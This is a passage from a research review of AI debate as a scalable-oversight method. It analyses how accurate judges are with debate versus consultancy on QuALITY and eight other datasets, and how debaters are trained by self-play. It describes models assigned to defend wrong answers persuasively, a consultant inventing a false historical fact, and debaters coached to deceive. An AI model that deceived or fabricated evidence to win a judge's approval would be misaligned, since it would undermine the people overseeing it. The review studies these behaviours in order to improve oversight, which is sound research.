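Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo debate and judge with debaters limited to quotes, limited to arguments, or allowed both. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with the usual combination, and least accurate with arguments alone. Consultancies followed the same order. They explain that a debater defending a wrong answer can lie more easily when it does not have to quote, and that any prose helps it persuade. They kept arguments in their main experiments because arguments make transcripts easier for people to read and are closer to how people would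 use debate in practice.

Parrish and colleagues' earlier single-turn study had a similar result. Human judges who could see the story did worse when arguments accompanied the snippets. The two experiments were quite different, but both suggest that judges benefit from the evidence and not from the prose around it.

If the debaters in the ablation filled the same word limit with quotes alone, the judge saw more of the story, which could account for some of the advantage. The ablation also used only model judges, and people may need some explanation to make sense of isolated quotes. Debaters who can only quote are still opponents, each choosing the passages that best support its own side, so the result is not evidence that one debater would do as well as two.

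Extra rounds did not help model judges either. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, and the judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got significantly worse after the second round. A one-round debate consists of two separate opening statements, with no replies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly reported that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference on code and logic problems. But consultancy improved with more rounds, perhaps because asking repeated questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant.

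Khan and colleagues chose three rounds for their main experiments so that each debater could criticise its opponent in the second and defend itself in the third. They also wanted to prevent human judges from stopping too soon, as some of Michael and colleagues' judges had. The human judges may have benefited more from the later rounds than the models did. Of the 16 who answered a survey partway through the project, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. But 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes.

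Many of the human judges' mistakes also involved quotes. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts in the final test and recorded one or more contributing causes for each.

| Cause | Share of wrong consultancy verdicts | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
| The side with the correct answer chose its quotes badly | 13% | 67% |
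| The debater with the correct answer did not respond well enough to its opponent | – | 26% |
| The correct answer was hard to show with quotes | 5% | 26% |
| The judge misread the transcript or overlooked key evidence | 11% | 25% |

In many of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the correct answer did not quote a line in the story that would have settled the question. Poor replies contributed to about a quarter of the wrong verdicts, so argument seems to matter to people, though less than the choice of evidence.

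Combining verdicts may also improve accuracy partly by supplying more evidence. When Khan and colleagues pooled six people's verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy after debate rose from 88% to as much as 98%. Each person had read a different debate about the question, so the combined verdict drew on several selections of quotes. The researchers did not determine whether the improvement came from cancelling out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

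Verified quotes can't fully explain debate's success, because consultants could use them too and the model judge still scored 22 points lower with a consultant than with two debaters. An opponent supplies the quotes that a dishonest consultant would leave out. The study is therefore good evidence that two opposing debaters select evidence better than one consultant, but much weaker evidence that the judge learns anything from the arguments they exchange.

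Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, but argue that useful debates should have this feature anyway. A debater might quote trusted documents or data, run a simulation in a mathematical debate, or cite experimental results in one about physics. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a step in this direction, in which debaters had to tag their evidence and give the web address of its source.

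This is a good defence of the design for tasks such as checking what a long contract or report contains. It is less convincing when the hard part is working out what the evidence means. Exact matching can show that a sentence appears in a scientific paper, but not that the paper's conclusion follows from its data. Khan and colleagues ask whether the method would work when a question depends on far more evidence than one short story contains. They also point out that a strong model may have learned things it cannot trace to any source.

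### Why more persuasive debaters helped

Khan and colleagues' broader finding, stated in their paper's title, is that debating with more persuasive models leads to more truthful answers. To test this, they built 20 debaters from four models by varying how many drafts each debater chose from and how much it revised them. The debaters competed on 291 questions and received Elo ratings, as chess players do, based on how often they persuaded the judge.

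Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When copies of the same debater faced each other on the separate set of 400 questions, the judge was more accurate if the debaters had higher ratings. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated, though on a different set of 32 questions. In consultancy, by contrast, choosing the most persuasive of more drafts lowered accuracy because it helped consultants most when they were defending a wrong answer.

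The difference between the two protocols is some of the study's best evidence that competition helps. The same pressure to persuade made judges more accurate when there was an opponent but less accurate when there was none.

Persuasiveness in this setup is partly skill at quoting. The stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes. GPT-4-Turbo's quotes were nearly all genuine, which Khan and colleagues think is one reason for its success. A story usually contains better evidence for the correct answer, so a debater that gets better at finding quotes should gain more when it argues for that answer. Without a tool that exposes invented evidence, selecting for persuasiveness could instead reward debaters for inventing convincing evidence.

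Other results on QuALITY are mixed. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy. Reedi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the two when they selected debating instructions for persuasiveness, but their test had only ten questions.

### Tasks on which debate failed

Before using QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and it mostly failed.

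They first used GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten benchmark tasks, including ones from MMLU. On every task except TruthfulQA, debate did worse than asking the model directly. The baseline was demanding because it was the best result from several ways of prompting a single model. GPT-4 also answered more than 70% of the questions on these tasks correctly without help, which left less room for improvement than there is when the judge can't see the story.

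The researchers then looked for a task on which the judge would do badly alone, and chose GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by experts, on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. They tried it and had the impression, without a measured comparison, that this time the debaters knew too little to make a persuasive case and so could not help the judge.

Finally, the researchers had Claude 2, a weaker model, judge debates between GPT-4 debaters on tasks such as MMLU. It did no better than when it answered by itself. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments, and thought the approach worth trying again with newer models.

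These failures affect how much we can conclude from the success on QuALITY. Khan and colleagues found a setting in which debate worked after trying several in which it did not, so QuALITY is not a random sample of the questions people might want to settle by debate. But the failures involved models from 2023 that had no training in debate, and the researchers did not take the failures as evidence that debate could never work on such tasks.

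Hiding the story also makes it much easier to improve on a judge that gets no help. A QuALITY judge has little to go on besides the facts it is given, while a judge that can try to solve an MMLU problem alone may find a few extra facts only a distraction.

### Debaters that concede

Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate research partly because its wrong answers are easy to argue for, so debaters rarely concede. The annotators' ratings also let researchers remove questions that have no clear answer.

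On MMLU and similar datasets, the debater assigned the wrong answer often had no plausible case. It might admit that its answer was wrong or point out the error in its own reasoning. Khan and colleagues attributed this to training that rewards honesty, and changing the instructions did not solve the problem on those datasets. They suggested using models trained only to be helpful.

Concessions make debate look better than it is, because they tell the judge which answer is right. Suppose that the judge is right in 70% of genuine contests, and that the wrong side concedes in a fifth of all debates. If the judge always gets those right, accuracy is

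0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 76%

The extra six points come from the wrong side conceding rather than from the judge weighing two cases. If the wrong side always conceded, accuracy would be 100%, but the judge would only be learning what the debater already believed. Khan and colleagues point out that this would be useless on a question the model did not know the answer to.

Concessions also raise consultancy scores, sometimes by more. In Fleming's replication, the judge was right in 82.5% of debates, but in only 32.5% of consultancies where the consultant defended the wrong answer. If the wrong side had conceded in an extra fifth of cases, debate accuracy would have risen by 3.5 points and average consultancy accuracy by almost seven, even though only half of the consultants defend a wrong answer. Concessions can therefore increase debate's gain over judging without help while reducing its lead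 over consultancy.

Small changes in wording caused concessions even on QuALITY. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of the consultant's instructions, concessions affected another 3% of the questions. When they gave the debater with the wrong answer separate advice on how to deceive, accuracy went up, but usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer.

They responded by giving both sides the same instructions and having each debater first restate the answer it would defend. They also evaluated changes to the instructions by the debaters' Elo ratings rather than the judge's accuracy. A debater that concedes loses the debate, so its rating falls even as the judge's accuracy rises.

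Some clues were less obvious than a concession. In the versions where a critic helped debaters revise their arguments, the debater with the wrong answer was more likely to mention the critique by accident. A judge could have learned to treat this as a sign of the wrong answer, so the researchers rejected any draft that contained the word "critique".

The problem persisted in models released after 2023. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which used Claude Opus 4.5, required each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position.

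A model can also defend a wrong answer less forcefully than it could without conceding, which is harder to detect than a concession. Some of the advantage that Khan and colleagues found for correct answers could come from this rather than from truth being easier to defend. The advantage grew as they selected for more persuasive arguments, which is some evidence against this explanation, since that selection should have removed the weakest defences of wrong answers. They still consider it unclear whether debate would work with models willing to deceive.

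## The same protocol on nine datasets

The positive results from 2023 and 2024 described so far all come from QuALITY, and Michael listed this reliance on one domain as a caveat in his talk. Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether those results carry over to other questions. They used much the same procedure as Khan and colleagues on nine question-answering datasets, with 128 questions from each and about five million language model calls in total. In three of the tasks, the debaters have a text that the judge cannot see, while in the other six everyone sees the same material.

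### Nine tasks and four judges

| Task | Questions | Hidden text | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Science-fiction stories | The story | The one Khan and colleagues used |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions of fact | A Wikipedia article | The opposite answer |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the correct answer | Random |
| GPQA | The same | None | Random |
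| MMLU | School and college subjects | None | Random |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | None | A program that computes a wrong answer |
| PrOntoQA | Logical deductions from stated premises | None | The correct reasoning with its statements negated |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | None | Random |
| MMMU | College questions with images | None | Random |

Gemini 1.5 Pro played every debater and consultant. Debates had three rounds, and in each round the two sides simultaneously wrote arguments of up to 150 words. For each argument, the debater wrote four drafts and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The researchers ran every consultancy question twice, once with the consultant on each side.

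The hidden-text tasks used quote-matching software like Khan and colleagues', but Kenton and colleagues changed the instructions to ask for "passages" instead of "quotes". When asked for "quotes", models often copied lines of dialogue, and they found nothing to copy in articles without characters.

The QuALITY questions came from the 400 that Khan and colleagues had already filtered. This part of the study repeats the earlier experiment with different models, so it can't show whether the result holds for less carefully selected questions about stories.

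If a judge scores 70% on the 128 questions of one task, the margin of error is about eight points either way. Most of the study's comparisons therefore pool all tasks of one type, giving 384 questions with a hidden text and 640 text-only questions without one. Kenton and colleagues charted the accuracies without printing the values, and gave p-values for some differences. Their study is better evidence of which condition did better than of how large the difference was.

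### Debate compared with answering directly

The basic comparison is with direct answering, where the judge sees only the question, the two options and any image. On QuALITY, this is the no-story baseline.

| Judge | Debate with a hidden text | Debate without a hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than direct answering | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
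| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When the text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat consultancy, but every judge did best when it could read the text itself. Even Gemma 7B did better reading the text than judging a debate between two much stronger debaters. On this evidence, debate is useful when the judge cannot obtain or handle the text, but is a poor substitute for reading it.

When no text was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over direct answering mostly disappeared. Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate. They gave little weight to Gemini 1.5 Pro's result, because a judge identical to the debaters does not represent a weaker supervisor. They considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, and concluded that debate had a small benefit or none.

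The evidence for even a small benefit is weak. GPT-3.5's result is one of four tests on these tasks, so a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. But Gemini 1.0 Pro's result does not rule out a modest benefit.

Setting aside Gemini 1.5 Pro makes sense because the question is whether debate helps a weaker judge. Gemma 7B is harder to dismiss, because people supervising a far more capable system might be in a similar position. Shah and colleagues cite a 2019 suggestion by Irving and Askell that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. Gemma 7B's results fit that suggestion, but finding out whether people are above the minimum requires experiments with human judges.

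The image task provides little evidence about weak judges because Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only one of the four models that could process images, was both judge and debater. Debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11) in a test of only 128 questions. In their main text, Kenton and colleagues describe consultancy as significantly worse than the other methods on this task, but in their appendix they report that the difference between consultancy and debate did not have a low p-value.

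### Other differences between the tasks

Debate's advantage over direct answering was clearest on tasks with a hidden text, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The QuALITY questions use a wrong option that readers had found tempting, while MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA use a random one. The random options probably raise the score for direct answering, which leaves less room for debate to help.

Some of the other datasets may also have artifacts. Chandak and colleagues' small model, for example, did well on a two-option version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. In PrOntoQA, Kenton and colleagues made the wrong option by changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa throughout the correct reasoning. If the correct reasoning contains few negations, the wrong version will contain many, and a judge might notice the difference without following the logic.

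GSM8K has a subtler flaw, which is that one of the four judges, Gemini 1.0 Pro, produced the answer options. It wrote 32 programs for each problem, and the researchers chose one that gave the right answer and one that did not. Because the wrong option is its own mistake, Gemini 1.0 Pro may be more likely than the other judges to choose it, which would lower its score for direct answering.

Most of these features would raise the score that judges reach without debate, making debate look less useful than it is. The weak results on tasks without a hidden text therefore don't prove that debate cannot help there. But the same reasoning applies to QuALITY, where a tempting wrong option and a story the judge hasn't seen leave unusual room for debate to raise the score.

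### GPQA with and without an explanation

GPQA is the only dataset in the study with both a hidden-text and an ordinary version, so it offers the closest thing to a matched comparison. Both versions have questions of the same subjects and difficulty, random wrong options, and the same information for a judge answering directly. Apart from chance differences in the questions and options drawn, any difference in the debate gain should come from the debates.

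Kenton and colleagues report that the QuALITY result generalised to the other hidden-text tasks, and that results on tasks without a hidden text were mixed. This suggests that debate helped more on GPQA when there was a text to quote. They plotted the two versions of GPQA separately but ran significance tests only for whole groups of tasks, so they did not test this difference.

The comparison also has a serious flaw, because the hidden text in GPQA is an expert's explanation of why the correct answer is correct. A QuALITY story describes events and leaves the reader to work out what they imply, whereas the GPQA explanation states the conclusion. Suppose a question asks which of two compounds reacts faster, and the explanation says compound A. The debater defending A can quote that sentence, and software will verify the quote. The debater defending B has to argue against the only source available.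 If the judge then chooses A, it has done little more than recognise a verified answer.

The explanation gives the debaters both verified passages and the scientific knowledge that Khan and colleagues' debaters seemed to lack on GPQA. A larger debate gain on GPQA-extractive could therefore come from better arguments, verified quotations or both.

Two changes would make the comparison more useful. Researchers could give both debaters the explanation but forbid them to quote it, which would isolate the effect of better-informed arguments. They could also replace the explanation with a textbook chapter that contains the relevant science without discussing the question, so that debaters would have to apply the text, as they do with a story.

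Kenton and colleagues chose MMMU questions that come with an explanation of the answer, so that someone could later make a hidden-text version of the image task too. If the debaters saw those explanations, that version would have the same flaw as GPQA-extractive.

### BoolQ and judges who already know the answer

A different weakness of BoolQ is that the judge may not need the hidden text. Its questions are about facts in Wikipedia, and Kenton and colleagues thought that language models probably know much more about these than about the events in QuALITY's stories.

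One BoolQ question asks whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. According to the article, the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. The debater defending "true" quotes this and argues that the cystic duct is therefore part of the common bile duct and essentially the same. The other quotes the same statement and points out that two ducts that join to form a third are distinct from it. A model with basic knowledge of anatomy can answer without either argument. Unlike in a typical QuALITY debate, both sides rely on the same evidence and disagree only about what it means.

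Prior knowledge of the answers shrinks the gain from debate, just as memory of a story does. By the earlier formula, a gain of 25 points for a judge with no prior knowledge falls to 10 points for a judge with prior knowledge of 60% of the answers. A small gain on BoolQ is therefore weak evidence against debate.

Kenton and colleagues sensibly recommend BoolQ as a first check before other tasks, because the articles are short and, in their experience, the results often follow the same pattern. But the evidence that the QuALITY result extends to other hidden texts comes from two tasks, one in which the text explains the answer and another in which the judge may not need the text.

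### Errors when there is nothing to quote

Khan and colleagues traced most wrong debate verdicts to badly chosen quotes by the debater defending the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues found quite different causes when they examined 24 wrong verdicts by Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, in debates without a hidden text.

Twelve of the debates were about PrOntoQA, and the judge made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, which is how debate is supposed to help, but the judge failed to act on it. The researchers looked only at failures, so the sample does not show how often a rebuttal succeeded.

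The causes were more varied in the 12 TruthfulQA debates:

- In six, the question was ambiguous and the debater defending the wrong answer exploited the ambiguity.
- In two, the debater defending the correct answer argued badly.
- In two, the judge was inattentive and let the wrong side direct it to only part of the question.
- In one, the judge made an error of logic.
- In one, the judge could not have decided without checking an outside source.

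Half of these failures are due more to the questions than to debate. Khan and colleagues filtered out QuALITY questions that careful readers had found ambiguous, but Kenton and colleagues describe no such filter for TruthfulQA. Some of QuALITY's advantage as a debate task may therefore come from its cleaner questions rather than from hiding the story from the judge.

Without a text, debaters and consultants can also invent facts that no software will check. In one published TruthfulQA consultancy about how long ago a computer program first beat a professional at Go, the consultant claims that this happened in 1996. When the judge asks for the names of the program and the player, the consultant names a program called Handtalk but never names the player, blaming poor records. The judge correctly rejects the claim, but it already knew about AlphaGo's much more famous victory. A judge without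 that knowledge might have been easier to persuade.

### Why consultancy is a weak comparison

Debate beat consultancy across the nine tasks. This seems to be the study's most general result in favour of debate, but Kenton and colleagues themselves considered consultancy a weak baseline.

The lead over consultancy also means different things on different tasks. Suppose a judge scores 70% on a mathematics task by answering directly. In consultancy, it believes the consultant on half of the questions, whichever side the consultant is on, and relies on its own opinion for the rest. Its accuracy is

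0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 70% = 60%

If debate neither helped nor misled this judge, the judge's accuracy would stay at 70%. Debate would then lead consultancy by ten points only because consultancy had lowered the judge's accuracy.

If the same judge could only guess at questions about an unseen story, it would score 50% both alone and with the consultant, so a useless debate would have no lead over consultancy. A lead is therefore better evidence for debate when the judge knows nothing about the text. On tasks without a hidden text, debate roughly matched direct answering, so much of its lead over consultancy probably reflects how badly judges did with the consultant.

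A small flaw in the instructions may have made consultancy slightly worse on those tasks, though it probably mattered little. The consultancy prompt for judges included a warning not to trust unverified quotes, although there was no text to quote. The debate prompt for the same tasks had no such warning.

According to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), earlier debate experiments usually measured judge accuracy relative to consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that other researchers have criticised the version of consultancy with assigned answers as a benchmark, and uses an adviser that chooses its own answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also avoids forcing its consultant to defend wrong answers.

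### Letting the model choose its answer

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes, as this is closer to how people ordinarily use a model. They introduced a matching open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it believes and the other has to oppose it.

They first recorded how Gemini 1.5 Pro answered each question by itself, with the text if there was one. For open consultancy, they kept the existing consultancies in which the consultant had defended that answer. For open debate, they reused the existing debates and labelled whichever debater had defended that answer as the protagonist. Every debate has a protagonist, so the judge's overall accuracy is the same as in ordinary debate. The labels let them compare the judge's accuracy on questions that Gemini answered correctly and questions that it answered incorrectly.

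Kenton and colleagues report in the conference version of their paper that Gemini 1.5 Pro's own answers were correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% without one and 71% with images. Judges in open consultancy tended to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate they accepted the protagonist's answer less often, which made them somewhat less accurate when the protagonist was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

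Whether open consultancy or open debate gives more correct verdicts therefore depends on how often the model is right. In an example with invented figures, a judge accepts 90% of an open consultant's answers, whether they are right or wrong. In open debate, the same judge is correct 80% of the time when the protagonist is right and 50% when the protagonist is wrong.

| Share of questions the model gets right | Judge accuracy in open consultancy | Judge accuracy in open debate |
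|---|---|---|
| 88% | 80% | 76% |
| 80% | 74% | 74% |
| 71% | 67% | 71% |

When the model is right 88% of the time, open consultancy gives more accurate verdicts than debate, even though the judge catches only a tenth of the model's errors in open consultancy and half in debate. The two methods are equally accurate when the model is right 80% of the time.

In the experiment, open consultancy was more accurate than debate on tasks with a hidden text. On tasks without one, and on tasks with images, the two methods were roughly equal for the strongest judge, but weaker judges did worse with debate. An earlier version of the paper described the two methods as roughly equal on these tasks, so the final version is less favourable to debate.

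Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage for debate because they are interested in using judges' verdicts to train models. A judge that accepts all of a model's answers would reward the wrong ones along with the right ones, and training could then entrench the mistakes. Catching errors therefore matters more for training than the overall score suggests. But rejecting more correct answers is also a drawback in a training signal, and the experiment did not measure how training on either signal would affect a model.

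Judges did about equally well in open and ordinary consultancy when the consultant was right, but worse in open consultancy when the consultant was wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. Ordinary consultancy assigns wrong answers regardless of difficulty, so it includes many false claims that are easy to spot.

### Smaller benefits from better debaters

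Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts on QuALITY. To see whether this holds more widely, Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one draft per argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with four drafts per argument. They used 512 pairings in one-round debates, split equally across the nine datasets, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the main judge.

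Higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts on tasks with a hidden text. On the other tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and made less difference to accuracy. Every debater was more persuasive when defending the correct answer, but this advantage grew with skill only on the hidden-text tasks, where it grew slightly. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the earlier finding may not generalise well beyond QuALITY. With about 57 pairings per dataset, the study could easily have missed a small effect on any one task.

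They suggest that debaters matter more when the text is hidden from the judge, because the judge then depends on them for information. This fits Khan and colleagues' observation that their stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes. On a mathematics problem, a debater cannot improve its case by finding a better passage.

Choosing the best of four drafts seemed to make Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive, but it did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The researchers saw this as mildly bad news for training debaters to be persuasive, since picking the most persuasive draft roughly approximates such training.

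### Criticisms of QuALITY

Kenton and colleagues credit QuALITY with a controlled information gap, clear answers and plausible wrong options, but they have three criticisms of it as a test of debate.

First, Khan and colleagues found no benefit from extra rounds, so judges may be able to answer from the opening statements without hearing a rebuttal. Second, the quotes-only test suggested that verified quotes contribute more than arguments do. Third, people supervising a much more capable system may not have a tool that can verify its evidence this way.

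Their own results weaken the first criticism. When they cut debates from three rounds to one, they found no significant effect on any type of task. If story questions were the only ones where rebuttals didn't help, longer debates should have helped with logic or mathematics. The problem may instead lie with the models, since the PrOntoQA failures suggest that judges sometimes cannot use a correct rebuttal.

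The results on other tasks support the second and third criticisms, which are more specific to the hidden-story setup. On tasks with no text for software to check, debate still beat consultancy but lost most of its advantage over no help.

Kenton and colleagues also found a possible artifact in the order of the answer options. Their judges often favoured the first or second answer regardless of content, and did so more in debate than in other conditions. They learned from Khan and colleagues that the earlier tests with only one order had always put the correct answer first, so a preference for either position would have changed the score. Khan and colleagues recommended running each question in both orders to balance out the preference. Kenton and colleagues found that random ordering worked about as well on average.

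### Untrained judges and Google DeepMind's view

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate despite the mixed results. They suspected that the judges' training favoured direct answering, since developers tune and test models on ordinary questions, and models rarely have to decide between two opposing arguments. A little training in judging debates might therefore reveal a benefit that does not appear with untrained judges.

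Radhakrishnan's experiment at Anthropic gives this some support, because training improved the judge that read debates but not the blind judge. But it used QuALITY, so it does not show that training would help where there is no hidden text. Kenton and colleagues tried simpler ways to help the judge. Giving it six worked examples made no significant difference, and asking it to reason in writing before answering either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. They thought that weak judges might be replacing the debaters' reasoning with worse reasoning of their own.

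They also noted that they had only prompted existing models, whereas the theory of debate concerns models trained to win. Their debaters' earlier training had encouraged honesty, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers.

In 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind summarised the study as showing that, without hidden information, debate does not significantly outperform asking a weak judge directly. This is slightly more negative than the results, given GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037, but it fairly describes the overall pattern. They still planned to focus most on debate among the methods they considered for improving human oversight, mainly because they found its theoretical properties more promising than relying on a strong model to generalise well from a weak supervisor's labels.

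They also said that choosing tasks for future experiments is difficult. If a task is too simple, ordinary human feedback already works and debate adds nothing. If it is too complex, current models cannot debate it well enough for training to start. They proposed debates about difficult programming problems and the accuracy of factual claims, with human experts as judges. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommended the 2025 paper as the best account of their team's overall approach, though they said the team now focused more on putting its work into production.

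## Training debaters on QuALITY

Most researchers studying debate have only prompted existing models to argue. Radhakrishnan's project at Anthropic trained debaters but did not find that stronger ones made the judge clearly more accurate. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael were the first to report that training debaters improved the judge's accuracy, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their result depends heavily on QuALITY because they used it to tune and test both the debaters and the judge.

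### How the training works

The debaters are copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge is a tuned version of GPT-4-Turbo. The judge is much more capable than the debaters, so their only advantage is that they can read the story. The questions come from QuALITY-HARD, with the best distractor as the wrong option. Each debater writes an opening speech without seeing the other's, then writes a reply. The judge reads all four speeches, with verified quotes marked, and gives its verdict and confidence.

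Arnesen and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 2,574 speeches from earlier QuALITY debates. Human debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment had written 564 of them, and Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debaters the rest. The model then practised against copies of itself:

1. The researchers pick one side of a debate as the target.
2. At each of its turns, the target writes two alternative speeches. Two openings, each with two possible replies, make four transcripts.
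3. The judge reads every transcript and gives its confidence in the target's answer.
4. A reply's score is the judge's confidence in that transcript. An opening's score is the average over the two transcripts that contain it.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring speech of each pair.

The usual version of this method treats the higher-scoring speech as simply better, however small the margin. Arnesen and colleagues instead set the strength of the preference to

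P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7(C₀ − C₁)))

where C₀ and C₁ are the two speeches' scores. If the scores are 80% and 60%, P is about 80%. If they are 61% and 60%, P is about 52%, and the pair teaches the model almost nothing.

Two rounds of practice each added 7,512 pairs of speeches, drawn from 1,252 questions. The scores don't depend on which answer is correct, so a debater gains as much from winning with a wrong answer as with a right one. The researchers trained consultants the same way, to convince the judge without an opponent.

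### The four-point rise

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. When copies of the same version debated each other, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters (p < 0.000001). Arnesen and colleagues show the judge's accuracy at the start and end of training only on a chart. The average across all versions was 77%, so a steady rise would have taken it from about 75% to 79%.

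The p-value must be based on more than one verdict per question. The test set had 433 questions, so a four-point rise in accuracy is about 17 of them. Even if 17 verdicts had changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, a test on those changes would give a p-value of about 1 in 65,000. The extra evidence could have come from repeated debates, intermediate versions of the model or the judge's confidence. More data on the same questions strengthens the evidence that accuracy rose on those 433, but is less useful for estimating how large the rise would be on others.

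Unlike training debaters, training consultants did not make the judge more accurate. The judge sided with the first version of the consultant 36% of the time and with the final version about half of the time.

The fully trained debater's speeches also contained 96% more quoted words than those of the first version. The consultant's contained 70% fewer, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. The debater's increase fits Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters, who also quoted more, led to more accurate verdicts. Because the researchers did not hold the amount of quotation constant, some or all of the four points could come from showing the judge more of the story. Not all the extra quotation was useful. In one published debate about what a man wants to ask his girlfriend, a trained debater quotes a long passage about him kicking a broken lift.

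### Two cases without rebuttal

Debate gives the judge a case for each answer and also lets each side attack the other's case. To separate the effects of these two features, Arnesen and colleagues added two forms of consultancy to the original one, which they call single consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant's case for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together and gives one verdict, but neither consultant has seen the other's speeches.

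The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over all versions of the debaters or consultants. It also splits the questions by whether the first version of the debater would defend the correct answer if given the choice, which it did on 66% of them.

| Format | All questions | Debater prefers the correct answer | Debater prefers the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
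| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate leads single consultancy by nine points but double consultancy by only two. Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy therefore comes from giving the judge a case for both answers, which doesn't require either side to reply to the other. Michael and colleagues' human experiment had no condition similar to double consultancy, and this result supports the suspicion that much of debate's ten-point lead there came from the second advocate's evidence.

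Even the last two points may not come from rebuttal, because the debaters and consultants were trained differently. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for one-turn contests, in which nobody can reply. In this format, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, so any difference in accuracy must come from training. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start, but in the second half of training it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant. The difference was statistically significant except against the final consultant. Competing against an opponent apparently taught the debaters to write more useful opening speeches. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn ones, so rebuttal can explain little of debate's advantage.

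Debate leads double consultancy by only 0.3 points on questions where the debater prefers the correct answer, but by 3.7 points on the others. This may be because replies matter more when the story's evidence is harder to read, although the difference in training could produce the same pattern.

The rebuttals were often poor. In the debate about the girlfriend, one answer is that the man wants her to live with him for a while, and the other is that he wants her to marry him forever. The debater defending the first answer claims in its opening speech that its opponent's quote is not in the text, before the opponent has said anything. In its reply, it makes the same claim about a sentence that the software has verified, then quotes that sentence itself. A judge would be right to ignore such a reply. The experiment is good evidence that rebuttals by a small model add little on these questions,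 but it cannot show what competent rebuttals would add.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that an extra round of debate helped when training models on mathematics with a weaker judge.

The size of debate's lead also depends on how readily the judge believes a consultant. Before tuning, GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues tuned it partly to correct this. They also told it to consider whether the consultant would have had stronger arguments if its answer were correct. These changes may partly explain why debate's lead over a single consultant was only 9 points, compared with 22 for Khan and colleagues'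 model judge, though the questions and debaters differed too.

### What tuning on QuALITY leaves open

The researchers tuned the judge on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from the same two earlier projects. They followed a suggestion by Michael and colleagues for judges that might remember the stories, and trained it to predict the human judges' verdicts and confidence rather than the correct answers. But the human verdicts were right about 90% of the time, so a judge that remembered a story could use that memory to predict most of them.

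The test questions came from QuALITY's development set, which both earlier projects had also used. Michael and colleagues took 41% of their questions from it. Arnesen and colleagues therefore excluded questions that appeared in the training transcripts, along with other questions about the same stories. This prevents the judge from reusing a verdict it learned during tuning or quotations it saw in a transcript about the same story, and prevents the debaters from copying an argument that had worked on the same question.

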